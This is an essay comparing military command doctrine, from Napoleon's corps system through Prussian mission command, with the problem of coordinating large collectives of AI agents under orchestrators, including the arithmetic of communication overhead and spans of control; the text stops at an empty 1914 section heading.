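# Military command doctrine as a model for large collectives of AI agents

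## Command, friction and the cost of coordinating many agents

Military command doctrine consists of the written principles that armed forces use to teach officers how to direct large numbers of people. In most Western armies it now centres on mission command, in which a superior sets the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Prussian officers developed its forerunner in the nineteenth century. Later armies adopted it because in war orders arrive late, reports are often wrong, and no headquarters can make every decision a battle requires.

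People who build AI systems have begun to face a similar problem. A company can run hundreds or thousands of AI agents from one trained model on connected tasks, forming an AI collective. Some writers on AI expect these collectives to outperform human organizations because anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of a capable model, while a firm cannot duplicate its best engineer. The copies also start with the same knowledge and can read one another's notes in seconds.

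Experience with large organizations suggests otherwise. They spend much of their effort keeping their members' work consistent, and the share of effort spent this way, called coordination overhead, tends to grow with size. Individual skill does not remove it, since a thousand excellent engineers who each rewrite the same file will still produce conflicting versions. How much a shared model would lower this overhead is an open question. Armies are one place to look for an answer, because they have had to run very large groups under bad conditions.

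### Agents, copies and orchestrators

An agent is an AI model that runs with tools and a task and can take many steps by itself. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish three layers. The model interprets, reasons and chooses actions. The agent is the model plus memory, tools and a loop that keeps it working from one step to the next. The deployed system combines agents and human operators within an organization. If a user asks for a repair to a faulty program, a model alone returns a suggested correction, while an agent opens the files, makes the change, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again, perhaps for hours.

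A copy, or instance, is one of several running agents that use the same trained model. Copies share everything the model learned in training, but not what each has read and done since it started. Two copies working on different halves of a program know the programming language equally well, but if one renames a function, the other won't find out unless it gets a message or checks a shared record. Shared training can also lead to correlated errors, which are mistakes that several agents make because of a common cause. If the model has learned something false about a software library, a thousand copies may build on it, and a copy that checks another's work may miss the mistake.

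An orchestrator is an agent that divides work, assigns it to other agents and combines the results. Its role is roughly that of a commander and staff in an army. Richard and colleagues warn that when agents delegate to agents, activity speeds up and spreads, leaving less time between a failure and its consequences. They add that some behaviours appear only when agents work together, so testers who examine each agent alone will miss them. Their argument, based on a review of 240 documented testing practices, gives good reason to examine whole collectives, but they do not measure how often collectives fail.

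Military writers on AI usually don't ask whether command doctrine could bring order to groups of AI agents. War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025), for instance, is about the reverse, how AI tools will change command among soldiers.

### Command, control, friction and fog

Command is the authority to direct forces, and control is the means of following and correcting what they do. The U.S. Army's doctrine publication *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) bases control on comparing the current situation with the one the commander wants and deciding whether the plan needs to change. This comparison depends on feedback, so information has to travel up and sideways as well as down. Mission command is one approach to command and control. The 2012 edition used "mission command" for the approach, the equipment and the whole activity, so the 2019 edition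 brought back "command and control" to end the confusion.

The vocabulary for what goes wrong comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, after his death. Friction is his word for the many small difficulties that pile up in war, such as a bridge too weak for the guns, a messenger who takes the wrong road, or a unit that burns more fuel than the tables predicted. "Everything in war is very simple, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. Fog of war is uncertainty about one's own forces, the enemy and the situation. Clausewitz thought it affected three quarters of the things on which action in war depends.

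For an agent, friction is an expired password, a full disk or a test that fails at random, and fog is an outdated picture of the shared files.

The Army concludes that a system of command should leave room for uncertainty and not try to impose perfect order, because no plan covers every possibility and no single person knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to direct everything. A larger formation takes longer to carry out a task, so its commander has to decide earlier, using older information about what will matter. A big force therefore faces more uncertainty than a small one, even when its people are just as good.

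### One order written two ways

Detailed command is command by specific instructions and close supervision. Earlier Army doctrine set it beside mission command as one of two variations, as Wilbeck noted in *Command in the Objective Force*. An invented example makes the contrast concrete. A battalion commander wants a bridge and gives the job to Company B. Under detailed command the order might run:

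> Company B leaves the assembly area at 0400 and moves in column by the eastern road. It halts at the wood at 0515 and reports by radio. Mortars fire on the bridge from 0550 to 0600. Two platoons then attack along the road and the third follows at 300 metres. The company reports when it reaches the bridge and waits there for permission to cross.

Under mission command the same task might read:

> The brigade's tanks must be across the river by 0800, before the enemy's reserve can arrive. Company B takes the bridge, undamaged, by 0630. When it has finished, tanks can cross and no enemy gun can fire on the crossing. The battalion's mortars support Company B until 0700. Company A is attacking the village, so Company B does not fire into it.

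Suppose Company B finds the eastern road under water at 0430. Under the first order, the captain radios for new instructions and waits, and if the radio fails he is stuck. Under the second, he takes another track. Then suppose the enemy blows up the bridge at 0600. The task is now impossible under either order, but the second also gave the reason for it, which still holds because tanks still have to get across. A captain who knows of a ford upstream can seize that instead and report what he has done.

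The sentence about the tanks and the description of the finished state together make up the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when orders no longer fit. The Army wants it to be at most a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels below the commander can remember without the written order. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023), commanders direct the "what" and the "why", and subordinates work out the "how".

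Ulysses S. Grant's letter to William T. Sherman of 4 April 1864, during the American Civil War, is a real order of this kind. Grant wanted General Johnston's Confederate army broken up and the resources of the country behind it damaged. He expressly declined to lay down a plan of campaign, but he asked to see Sherman's as soon as possible. Sherman answered on 10 April with his plan and restated Grant's purpose in his own words, including the need to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. The reply gave Grant an easy way to check that Sherman had understood him before anyone marched, without dictating Sherman's method.

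Mission command has its own risks. At the ford, for example, if another unit has planned to shell that spot, Company B walks into its fire, and the battalion learns of the danger only when the captain reports. The Army therefore requires subordinates to weigh the benefit of departing from orders against the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. They should call first if time allows. If they cannot get through, or would lose the opportunity by waiting, they should act within the commander's intent.

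For the same reason, armies do not use mission command evenly. An attack through a minefield, a river crossing or a helicopter landing needs many units to do exact things at exact moments, so the Army accepts tighter central control there. A pursuit needs much less central control. The need can also change within a single operation. A helicopter assault requires precise timing during the flight and landing, but not in the ground fighting that follows. In *Creating Effective Command and Control*, the U.S. Marine Corps gives up precision and certainty, which it considers out of reach in war anyway, to gain speed and agility.

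### The seven principles

The Army lists seven principles on which mission command depends:

- **Competence:** commanders, soldiers and units can do their jobs to standard, through training, schooling and experience.
- **Mutual trust:** superiors, subordinates and neighbouring units have confidence that they can rely on one another.
- **Shared understanding:** people at every level have a common grasp of the situation, the purpose and the problem.
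- **Commander's intent:** a brief statement of purpose and end state guides action when the plan fails.
- **Mission orders:** orders state the results to attain and leave the method to the subordinate.
- **Disciplined initiative:** subordinates have a duty to act within the intent when orders no longer fit, and to report when they can.
- **Risk acceptance:** commanders weigh danger against gain and accept some of it, since waiting for certainty can cost more.

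The 2019 edition added competence to an earlier list of six principles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*. It belongs there because the others depend on it. Commanders give authority to people whose ability they have seen. Shared understanding takes time to build, lasts only if people keep talking, and is never complete. The Army expects each level of command to see the situation slightly differently and asks for agreement on the outcome, not on how to reach it.

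These principles are an aim that armies fall short of in practice. While the U.S. Army was still revising the doctrine, General Townsend, who was in charge of its training, said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" because what their superiors did differed from what the principles promised (U.S. Army, *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*). NATO has adopted mission command for the whole alliance, yet its members apply it in markedly different ways. An army's past success therefore cannot count as a success for the doctrine merely because the army professed it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) answer "Yes and No" to the question of whether several of the principles can apply to machines.

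### The arithmetic of 1,200 agents

If each of 1,200 agents on one job may need to talk to every other, the number of pairs is n(n−1)/2, or 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400. This number grows roughly with the square of the group's size, so doubling the agents roughly quadruples the pairs. It is an upper limit, since no sensible organization keeps all those lines open, but it explains why adding members eventually stops helping if nobody restricts who has to talk to whom.

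The usual restriction is a hierarchy. Its shape depends on the span of control, the number of subordinates one commander or supervising agent directs. With a span of 5, the 1,200 working agents need 240 supervisors, who need 48 above them, then 10, then 2, then 1 at the top, for a total of 301. With a span of 10, the layers are 120, 12, 2 and 1, for a total of 135. In general, N workers with a span of s need about N/(s−1) supervisors, which is the sum of the series N/s + N/s² + N/s³ and so on. This formula gives 300 for a span of 5 and 133 for a span of 10, slightly less than the actual totals because it doesn't round each layer up to whole supervisors.

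| Arrangement | Supervisors | Lines of communication | Steps between the most distant agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | 0 | 719,400 | 1 |
| Hierarchy, span of 5 | 301 | 1,500 | 10 |
| Hierarchy, span of 10 | 135 | 1,334 | 8 |

A hierarchy needs far fewer lines of communication, but it has drawbacks, including that supervisors do no direct work. They make up a fifth of the group when each has 5 subordinates and about a tenth when each has 10.

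The hierarchy also adds delay. A warning from one agent to another in a distant branch has to go up to the top and back down, and with a span of 5 it passes through nine supervisors. If each needs five minutes to read it, decide what to do and pass it on, the warning takes 45 minutes, during which the second agent keeps working on false assumptions. Faster agents shorten each step, but they also do more wrong work per minute before the warning arrives.

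Reports also lose detail on the way up. Suppose that every agent and every supervisor sends one page to the level above. With a span of 5, the 1,200 pages at the bottom become 240, then 48, then 10, then 2, so the agent at the top directs the whole enterprise from two pages. A span of 10 also ends in two pages, in fewer steps, but each supervisor has to condense ten pages, not five, into one. Orders lose accuracy on the way down too. If each level passes on the meaning correctly 95% of the time (a made-up figure), an order that crosses five levels arrives intact about 77% of the time.

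Military practice has remedies for each of these losses. Subordinates coordinate directly with their neighbours. If the five members of each lowest team all talk to one another, that adds 10 pairs per team, or 2,400 in all, and the total is still under one per cent of the 719,400 possible pairs. Liaison officers carry information directly between headquarters, skipping the layers in between. People are also expected to know the intent of the commander two levels up, so they can check what their immediate superior told them against it. Mission command reduces the number of messages. A captain who may choose his own road does not send a question up five levels and wait for the answer, and a force that needs fewer messages suffers less when its communications fail.

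Human attention partly limits how many subordinates one supervisor can manage. FEMA's *ICS Feature*, guidance from the US agency for disaster response, recommends three to seven, and ideally no more than five. An AI supervisor reads much faster than a person, so it may be able to manage 10 or more, although reading faster doesn't necessarily mean it can judge ten conflicting reports well.

The savings also depend on dividing the work so that agents seldom collide. *Commander's Intent* (Straight, 1996) compares soldiers with airmen on this point. A ground commander can divide a limited area among subordinates, who then seldom get in each other's way. Aircraft can strike anywhere in a theatre of war, so a central staff has to choose most of their targets. Straight thought this was one reason the US Air Force had been slow to write commander's intent into its doctrine. Software agents are like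 the aircraft, because any copy can open any file. An orchestrator, or a shared record of who is doing what, has to set the boundaries between them, or most of the 719,400 possible conflicts come back.

### A test for the cases

We can compare an army corps with a swarm of agents by asking what the superior delegated, what kept the separate parts consistent with one another, and what failed.

On the night of 9–10 July 1943, about 3,400 American paratroopers were sent into Sicily to form a buffer ahead of the US Seventh Army's landing from the sea. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. The plan failed, and units lost contact with their commanders. Delegation became almost total by accident, as small groups who had never expected to fight together chose their own targets. They cut telephone lines, set up roadblocks and ambushed nearby enemy units, and the highest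 German estimates put their number at ten times the real one. Their actions were consistent because of their training and their knowledge of what the landing was for.

The Army prints this story to illustrate initiative, and took it in part from a popular article on the web. The story was chosen because it was a success, and it includes no count of the groups that hid or achieved nothing. A whole army was also landing on the same coast. The job was unusually forgiving, too. Nearly any damage to the defenders, anywhere behind the beaches, helped, so the groups' efforts added up even though they could not talk to each other. If the 3,400 had been building one bridge together, the same scattered initiative would have produced parts that did not fit.

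## Napoleon's army corps and general staff, 1805–1815

Wind scattered the paratroopers over Sicily. Napoleon scattered his armies on purpose, because 200,000 men could neither march nor eat in one place.

A large army is hard to move and feed on a single road. If soldiers march four abreast with a metre between ranks, 200,000 of them fill about 50 kilometres of road, not counting guns, horses and wagons. At 30 kilometres a day, the rear sets off more than a day and a half after the front, and an enemy can beat the head of the column long before the tail arrives. At a kilogram a man, the column also eats 200 tonnes of food a day, and the first regiments to pass take the food from the villages along the road. Other armies of the period carried their food in wagon trains and moved at the wagons' pace. *Innovator or Imitator* (Wasson, 1998) puts the Russian army's march from Poland in 1805 at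 about ten kilometres a day.

Napoleon made the corps a permanent formation in 1800. Each corps was a small army of 20,000 to 40,000 men with its own infantry, cavalry, artillery, engineers and staff, usually under a marshal, the highest rank in the French army. Each took its own road and foraged in its own area. A corps of 28,000 would fill 7 kilometres of road, and its rear could reach its front in about two hours. The corps commander controlled his own heavy guns and cavalry. Quinn points out that an Austrian or Russian general commanding one wing of an army had to ask a higher headquarters for them, and could lose the battle while he waited.

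To keep separated corps safe, the French tried to keep each one within a day's march of the next, because they expected a corps to hold off a whole army for about a day. *What Napoleon Can Teach Western Land Forces About Winning Hybrid Wars*, in The National Interest, reprints Napoleon's statement that 25,000 to 30,000 men, well handled, could be left on their own. According to Everson, the leading corps usually met the enemy and fought for hours while others tried to get behind the enemy force. Around 1771, Pierre de Bourcet, who ran the French staff school, had already taught the idea of marching apart and fighting together, but for columns spread over 40 or 50 kilometres of mountain country. In 1805 Napoleon tried it on a front of about 225 kilometres.

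### The march to Ulm

In the summer of 1805 the French army was on the Channel coast, ready to invade England, when Austria and Russia joined Britain against France. An Austrian army of about 70,000 under General Mack moved into Bavaria to wait for the Russians. Napoleon planned to destroy it before they arrived. He dictated orders to his aide Daru for six hours without a break, according to Military History Now's *Napoleon's Ulm Campaign* (2020), and about 210,000 men set off for the Rhine.

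Seven corps, a cavalry corps and the Imperial Guard took part, so Napoleon directed about nine senior subordinates, a wide span of control by modern standards. The table lists each corps' route and its role in the trap.

| Corps and commander | Route | Task |
|---|---|---|
| I, Bernadotte | From Hanover through Würzburg | Hold the Munich area against the Russians |
| II, Marmont | Across the Rhine at Mainz | Turn west and cut off Ulm from the south |
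| III, Davout | Across the Rhine at Mannheim | Hold the Munich area with Bernadotte |
| IV, Soult | Across the Rhine at Speyer | Turn west and block the road to the Tyrol |
| V, Lannes | Across the Rhine at Strasbourg | Feint through the Black Forest, then close on Ulm |
| VI, Ney | Across the Rhine near Karlsruhe | Close on Ulm |
| VII, Augereau | From the coast across France | Stop any escape to the west |

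While Lannes and part of Murat's cavalry held Mack's attention in the Black Forest, the other corps marched past him to the north, then turned south to reach the Danube behind him. Some units marched 32 kilometres a day, according to World History Encyclopedia. By 7 October, when the French were crossing the Danube, their front had narrowed to about 80 kilometres. If six corps were evenly spaced (Augereau's was still far behind), the gap between neighbours shrank from 45 kilometres to 16, or from a day and a half's march to half a day's. The army spread out to move and find food, then closed up as it neared the enemy. According to Thiers's *Histoire du Consulat et de l'Empire*, Napoleon reached the river before Mack suspected that the French were there.

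Napoleon set each corps's route, destination and arrival date. In the account that Isegoria's *Napoleon pioneered an operational level of warfare* reproduces, the corps commander had to manage everything else, including the order of march, the foraging and any fighting on the way. Two years of drill on the coast had given the corps common habits, and they had a standing rule to march towards the sound of gunfire unless told otherwise.

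Parts of the plan went badly. The army carried only eight days' rations and issued them only when the enemy was close. Weapons and Warfare reports bad weather, uncertain food supplies and a request from Davout for permission to shoot hungry marauders. Napoleon also wrongly expected Mack to retreat east and sent most of the army south of the Danube to catch him, which left one of Ney's divisions, under General Dupont, alone on the north bank. About 25,000 Austrians attacked it. Dupont had nobody to ask for orders, so he acted on his own, counterattacking repeatedly and inflicting heavy losses before he withdrew. That fight helped to keep Mack's army trapped until he surrendered on 20 October. Over the campaign the Austrians lost about 60,000 men as prisoners, and the French lost about 6,000 men in all. The corps system deserves much of the credit, but Mack's decision to stay in place for two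 weeks also helped the French a great deal.

### Berthier's office

Marshal Louis-Alexandre Berthier, Napoleon's chief of staff from the 1790s until 1814, had to turn six hours of dictation into orders that a tired general could follow. According to a passage quoted in Isegoria's *The Emperor requests, general, that on receipt of this order you will…*, his special talent was writing precise orders for every unit of regimental size from even the sketchiest general commands. Napoleon once called for him seventeen times in one night.

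*The Command and Control of the Grand Armee* (Durham, 2009), which draws on standard histories, describes how Berthier, Napoleon's chief of staff, ran the general staff. He divided its work among four sections, each under a senior officer. The sections kept the maps, registers and army diary, reported on the army's condition, and carried out inspections. Every letter passed through Berthier, and any officer who reported directly to Napoleon had to give Berthier a copy. Berthier proofread each order, obtained Napoleon's approval and filed a copy. Several couriers then carried the order by different roads in case the enemy caught one, and each brought back a receipt from the corps that received it. An orchestrator running a team of AI agents does much of the same clerical work.

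Napoleon usually went to bed at about seven in the evening and got up around midnight, as the day's reports came in. He compared them with the map and dictated orders, which left at about three. If a corps 30 kilometres away sent its report at eight in the evening with a rider who covered ten kilometres an hour, the reply would arrive at six in the morning, based on information ten hours old. Napoleon also sent trusted aides to see for themselves what the reports left out. Each corps had a smaller staff organized on the same pattern, so paperwork from different corps looked alike.

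Berthier's staff did not plan. In 1806 Napoleon told Berthier to follow his commands strictly: "I alone know what I have to do." A year later Berthier told Ney that nobody knew the emperor's thoughts and that their duty was to obey.

### Dividing an army and delegating judgment

Those remarks are hard to reconcile with Wasson's view that Napoleon's corps commanders worked under mission-type orders and used their own judgment. Durham writes that Napoleon kept his generals well informed of his intentions, but also quotes the letters that contradict this.

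Much of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing between dividing an army and delegating judgment. Napoleon divided his army by giving each corps its own troops, road and food. Delegating judgment, as mission command requires, would also have meant telling the marshals the campaign's purpose and letting them change their part in it when the facts changed. A marshal in 1805 decided how to march and fight, but seldom where to go or whether going there still made sense. Wasson concedes that Napoleon often did not reveal his plan in detail, so the marshals largely did not know the commander's intent. This worked while Napoleon was within a night's ride of his corps.

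### Jena and Auerstedt

The campaign against Prussia in October 1806 showed how well the corps system could tolerate Napoleon's mistakes. He advanced with up to 200,000 men in three columns. According to Weapons and Warfare, each corps was half a day's march from its supporting corps and no more than a day from any other. With that spacing, Napoleon did not need to know where the Prussians were, because whichever corps met them could fight until the others arrived.

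By the evening of 13 October, Napoleon thought he had found the main Prussian army on the heights near Jena. That army was actually about 20 kilometres to the north, near Auerstedt. He was facing a smaller force under Prince Hohenlohe, with another under General Rüchel approaching. Napoleon ordered Davout, who was north of him, to march round into the enemy's rear. On the morning of the 14th, Davout's single corps of 26,000 ran into about 64,000 Prussians in the fog.

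At Jena the French had 96,000 men within reach by the end of the day, though only about 40,000 had to deploy. They routed some 46,000 enemy troops, losing 5,000 to 6,000 men while the enemy lost about 26,000. At Auerstedt Davout held his ground and then attacked. He lost about 7,100 men, more than one in four, and the Prussians lost 13,000 to 15,000. Luck played a part as well as Davout's skill, because the Prussian commander, the Duke of Brunswick, was mortally wounded early in the battle and nobody gave his army firm direction afterward. Napoleon is said to have doubted Davout's report that he had beaten the main Prussian army.

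Bernadotte's corps of about 20,000 fought at neither Jena nor Auerstedt. Late on 13 October 1806, Berthier wrote to Davout that if Bernadotte was with him the two could march together, but that the emperor hoped Bernadotte would already be at Dornburg, a river crossing between the two battlefields. Davout showed Bernadotte the letter. Bernadotte chose Dornburg, and spent the 14th getting his men over the difficult crossing and on to Apolda. Napoleon was furious and considered court-martialling him, yet Bernadotte had done what the letter said the emperor hoped he would do. Berthier had written it on the assumption that the main enemy force was at Jena, and Bernadotte, who knew only his destination, had little reason to question that. His corps was able to fight, and beat the Prussian reserve at Halle on 17 October.

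The defeat pushed Prussia into the reforms from which its own tradition of command grew.

### The marshals on their own, 1813

By August 1813 Napoleon was fighting Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden across a front too wide for one man to supervise. He put several corps under Marshal Oudinot to take Berlin, and several more under Marshal Macdonald to hold off the Prussian general Blücher. The allies had noticed that the French won mainly when Napoleon commanded in person, so at Trachenberg in July they agreed that none of their armies would risk a decisive battle against him, and that they would attack whichever French army he was not with. The figures below are from Keefe's *Failure in Independent Tactical Command*, a study of the three battles that followed.

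| Battle | French commander and army | Allied army facing him | French losses | Allied losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross Beeren, 23 August | Oudinot, 67,000 | 110,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Katzbach, 26 August | Macdonald, 100,000 | 104,000 | 25,000 | 4,000 |
| Dennewitz, 6 September | Ney, 62,000 | 110,000 | 22,000 | 10,500 |

In two weeks the marshals lost about 50,000 men and the allies lost 15,500. During that time the allies did fight Napoleon himself at Dresden, where he defeated them.

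Keefe disputes the usual explanation that Napoleon kept his methods to himself and never taught his marshals to command without him. He counted 76 letters of instruction from Napoleon to the marshals between 1 August and 5 September, and another 78 sent through Berthier. Macdonald received eighteen, which gave him a clear purpose (keep Blücher away from the main army) and let him adjust the details to the terrain. Several marshals, including Davout and Macdonald, had also done well in independent command in 1809.

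In Keefe's view, the marshals lacked the means to control an army once it was moving. Napoleon's staff in 1805 had numbered more than 4,500. Keefe estimates that Oudinot needed five or six hundred, but he apparently had only the staff of his own corps, which he was still commanding. His three corps advanced six to ten kilometres apart through woods with few roads between them, and one of them, 23,000 strong, met 38,000 Prussians while he was out of contact. Macdonald sent a corps on a flanking march over rain-soaked roads, 13 to 15 kilometres longer than the others' routes. By two in the afternoon he had brought 27,000 of his 67,000 available men into action. The flanking corps abandoned its route and marched to the sound of the guns, following a standing rule that gave it no information about what the battle required. It arrived at about six in the wrong place and added to the confusion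 of the retreat.

Ney reached his army with two or three staff officers. At Dennewitz he went forward into the fighting with one corps and lost sight of the others. Oudinot, now under Ney's command, arrived four hours late because he had waited for another corps to pass first, and it had taken a different road. His corps helped retake the left of the field, but Ney could not see this and ordered him across to the right. The general on the left begged Oudinot to leave at least one division. Oudinot followed the order exactly and moved his whole corps, and the French line collapsed.

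Keefe's count shows that Napoleon did give his marshals guidance, but it is weaker evidence that they had learned to do without him. Some of the guidance was wrong. He told Oudinot that about 60,000 "rabble" defended Berlin, when there were nearly twice as many. Keefe blames neither Napoleon nor the marshals for the missing staffs. That seems too kind to Napoleon, who had spent years building one headquarters that could handle several corps at once but had not built the two more he now needed.

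### Grouchy, 1815

Berthier did not rejoin Napoleon in 1815, and Marshal Soult took his place. History of War's *Berthier, Louis-Alexandre (1753-1815)* lists Soult's appointment as one cause of the defeat at Waterloo. On 17 June, the day after beating Blücher at Ligny, Napoleon sent Marshal Grouchy with about 33,000 men to follow the Prussians and find out whether they meant to join Wellington. Around noon on the 18th Grouchy heard the guns at Waterloo, about 20 kilometres away. General Gérard, one of his corps commanders, urged him to march towards them. Grouchy refused because his orders were to follow the Prussians.

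At about four, Grouchy received a letter that Soult had written at ten that morning. It told him to head for Wavre, where he was already going, but also to draw closer to the main army, which conflicted with the first instruction. It is doubtful that marching toward Napoleon at noon would have saved him, since the lanes were deep in mud and the Prussians had troops to spare to delay Grouchy. But Grouchy's task mattered only as a way to keep the Prussians away from Napoleon, and by that afternoon some 50,000 of them were on their way to Waterloo or already fighting there. Grouchy attacked the one corps they had left at Wavre and beat it the next morning. Then a messenger told him that Napoleon had lost the day before.

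## Prussian mission command, from the defeat of 1806 to 1914

Napoleon wrecked the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806, nine years before Prussian troops slipped past Grouchy. General Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau then led a group of officers who set out to rebuild it. *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century* (Rosseels, 2012) attributes the defeats partly to generals who could not take the initiative when the situation changed. Scharnhorst decided that Prussia needed many well-taught officers who could judge a situation for themselves, because it could not wait for another genius like Frederick the Great.

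Scharnhorst founded an academy for young infantry and cavalry officers. The reformers also enlarged the staffs of corps and divisions, and opened commands and staff posts to men from outside the nobility. Napoleon unintentionally helped by limiting the Prussian army to 42,000 men. The army kept its brighter officers, and Scharnhorst passed recruits through the ranks in a few months and sent them home trained. According to Wagner's *The Campaign of Königgrätz*, this system gave Prussia nearly 100,000 trained men when it turned on Napoleon.

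The reformers gave few people new decisions to make. In the infantry regulations of 1812, largely the work of General Yorck, only the skirmishers, who fought in loose order ahead of the main line, had to rely on their own judgment, while everyone else still moved on command. After Scharnhorst's death in 1813, conservatives sidelined many of his followers, and the regulations of 1847 were more rigid and almost twice as long.

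### Who could decide what

In December 1858 Prince William, who had just become regent, issued a cabinet order against superiors who intervene too early. He argued that such superiors spoil their subordinates' pleasure in the work, keep them from learning independence, and go on doing the job they held before their last promotion. According to Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, Prince Friedrich Karl, a corps commander, took up the order with enthusiasm and later boasted that no other army gave its officers such freedom.

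Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the Prussian General Staff from 1857 to 1888, applied the idea to whole armies. His 1869 instructions for senior commanders, written after the war with Austria, advised them to order no more than was strictly necessary and not to plan beyond what they could foresee. Higher headquarters were to issue shorter orders, and each level below was to add the detail it needed. An officer without orders was to act on his understanding of his superior's intent.

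The drill regulations of 1888 extended mission command to the company level. Sonnenberger (2013), in *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, quotes the rule that a battalion commander fights by giving his companies missions, and overrides them only when an obvious mistake could pull the battle in the wrong direction. In the foreword, Emperor Wilhelm II threatened to retire any officer who narrowed this freedom. Officers who broke the parade rules faced punishment, but those who misread the part about battle were to receive instruction.

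| Year | Document | Who gained what |
|---|---|---|
| 1812 | Infantry regulations | Skirmishers use their own judgment in a fight |
| 1858 | Prince Regent's cabinet order | Officers train their own units without early interference |
| 1869 | Moltke's instructions | Commanders of divisions, corps and armies choose their methods, and act on intent when orders are missing |
| 1888 | Drill regulations | Company commanders choose how to carry out a mission |
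| 1906 | Drill regulations | A subordinate has a duty to change or disobey an order that events have overtaken, and to report it |

Under the 1906 rule, a subordinate who departed from an order was fully responsible for doing so. The army also told its leaders that doing nothing was a worse fault than choosing the wrong method.

By then German officers called this way of commanding Auftragstaktik, from the words for "mission" and "tactics". Mission command descends from it.

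### Königgrätz, 3 July 1866

In June 1866 Prussia went to war with Austria over the leadership of the German states. Moltke had three armies along the frontier. The Army of the Elbe assembled around Torgau, Friedrich Karl's First Army near Görlitz, and the Second Army, under Crown Prince Frederick William, near Neisse in the east. Moltke planned for them to enter Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, by separate roads and meet on the battlefield.

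Moltke and his staff controlled the opening of the campaign centrally. In April he had argued for more railway capacity and a rapid mobilization in his *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria*. Prussia mobilized 490,000 men in fourteen days. Austria had begun ten weeks earlier and had still not finished on 5 June.

The separate advance was dangerous because General Benedek's Austrian army stood between the Prussian armies and could have attacked one before the others arrived. The king's advisers warned Moltke about this, but according to Malcolm's *Bohemia 1866* (1912), nobody understood the weakness better than Moltke.

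After the fighting began in Bohemia on 26 June, Moltke could reach his army commanders only by messenger. He and the king left Berlin on 30 June, and the telegraph link to the armies was not working until 2 July. In the meantime the armies fought their own battles under a general plan. Friedrich Karl often pursued his own aims because he believed in massing the whole force for one blow, even though he did not know where the Austrians were.

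Moltke did not know either. He feared that Benedek had withdrawn behind the river Elbe and, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, planned to send the Second Army across the river to get round him. On the evening of 2 July, First Army patrols found the Austrians on the near side, in front of the fortress of Königgrätz. Friedrich Karl decided to attack in the morning. At half past nine that evening he sent a rider to ask the Crown Prince for whatever troops he could spare, and soon afterwards he sent an aide to wake the king and Moltke.

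Moltke saw that this was probably the whole Austrian army and that Friedrich Karl could not beat it alone. Cancelling the attack overnight would have caused confusion, so he built a new plan around it. The First Army would hold the Austrians in front while the entire Second Army struck their right flank. A rider delivered the order to the Second Army at about four in the morning.

The First Army and the Army of the Elbe had about 140,000 men. The Crown Prince's Second Army, with another 115,000, was still hours away. On the First Army's left, General Fransecky's division pushed into a wood called the Swiepwald. He understood that he had to keep the Austrians busy until the Crown Prince came. Two Austrian corps turned to retake the wood, which weakened the flank the Crown Prince was about to attack. Fransecky lost 84 officers and about 2,100 men, and by noon his troops were close to defeat.

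Fransecky had asked the nearest Guards units, part of the Second Army, for help. General Constantin von Alvensleben had just received an order to take up a defensive position and go no further, but he marched to Fransecky's aid without waiting for a new one. General Bonin, who led another of the Crown Prince's corps, waited for his own army's orders, even though Moltke's rider had given him a letter that allowed him to set off before they came. The orders arrived by a quarter to eight, his leading troops moved at half past nine, and they reached the battle at about half past four.

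The rest of the Second Army had begun to arrive around noon. At half past three the king ordered a general advance, and the Austrians broke. The Prussian armies had converged so tightly that they could not easily turn to pursue, and the troops were exhausted. According to History of War's *Battle of Sadowa or Königgrätz, 3 July 1866*, Moltke failed to destroy the Austrian army as he had intended, but Austria made peace within the month.

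A direct order produced the decisive move. Nobody in the Second Army could have worked out from the general plan that Benedek had stopped in front of the Elbe, and Friedrich Karl had asked only for spare units. Commanders then relied on their shared understanding of the plan for what the order could not cover, so Fransecky stayed in the wood and Alvensleben came to him.

Moltke was also lucky. Victory depended on one rider finding his way in the dark and on the Crown Prince's men arriving in time, and they marched more slowly than Moltke expected. One of his assistants told him afterwards that he was now a great man, but would have been "the greatest scoundrel in the world" if the Crown Prince had come too late. Benedek helped by waiting to be attacked. The Prussians also had a breech-loading rifle, which a soldier could load lying down, and Malcolm thinks Austrian battalions repeatedly lost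 simply because their rifles were so much worse. Königgrätz is therefore weaker evidence for Prussian methods of command than its fame suggests.

### Steinmetz and Spicheren, August 1870

In the war against France four years later, Moltke planned to trap a French army just behind the border. The Second Army would hold it in front while General Steinmetz's First Army went round its flank. Instead, Steinmetz advanced directly on the French at Spicheren. His columns took over roads that Moltke had reserved for the Second Army and cut that army's leading troops off from its main body.

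Moltke had not planned a battle at Spicheren on 6 August. Prussian troops crossed the river Saar and attacked the heights beyond to protect their crossing. Other commanders heard the guns and marched towards them, as the army had taught them to do. The French withdrew, but the Prussians lost two men for every French casualty, whereas at Königgrätz the Austrians had lost four for every Prussian. The commanders had each followed the same sensible rule, but the battle they won ruined Moltke's plan to encircle the French.

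Moltke responded by taking back some of the freedom he had granted. He assigned each army its roads and directions, and sometimes sent orders straight to the corps. Steinmetz tried to protect his independence by hiding the location of his headquarters. Moltke was probably to blame for some of Steinmetz's later confusion, because the orders Steinmetz received around 14 August were ambiguous. On 18 August, though, Steinmetz attacked the French head-on near Gravelotte before the troops meant to turn their flank had started, and his men suffered terrible losses without gaining anything.

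Moltke let the Third Army, which operated further south, keep its broad freedom throughout, and he gave the other two theirs back once the armies no longer had to share roads. In its later account of these weeks, the General Staff justified Moltke's direct orders by the need to coordinate the armies. It did not judge Steinmetz, because the compilers wanted to encourage initiative.

### The Marne, 1914

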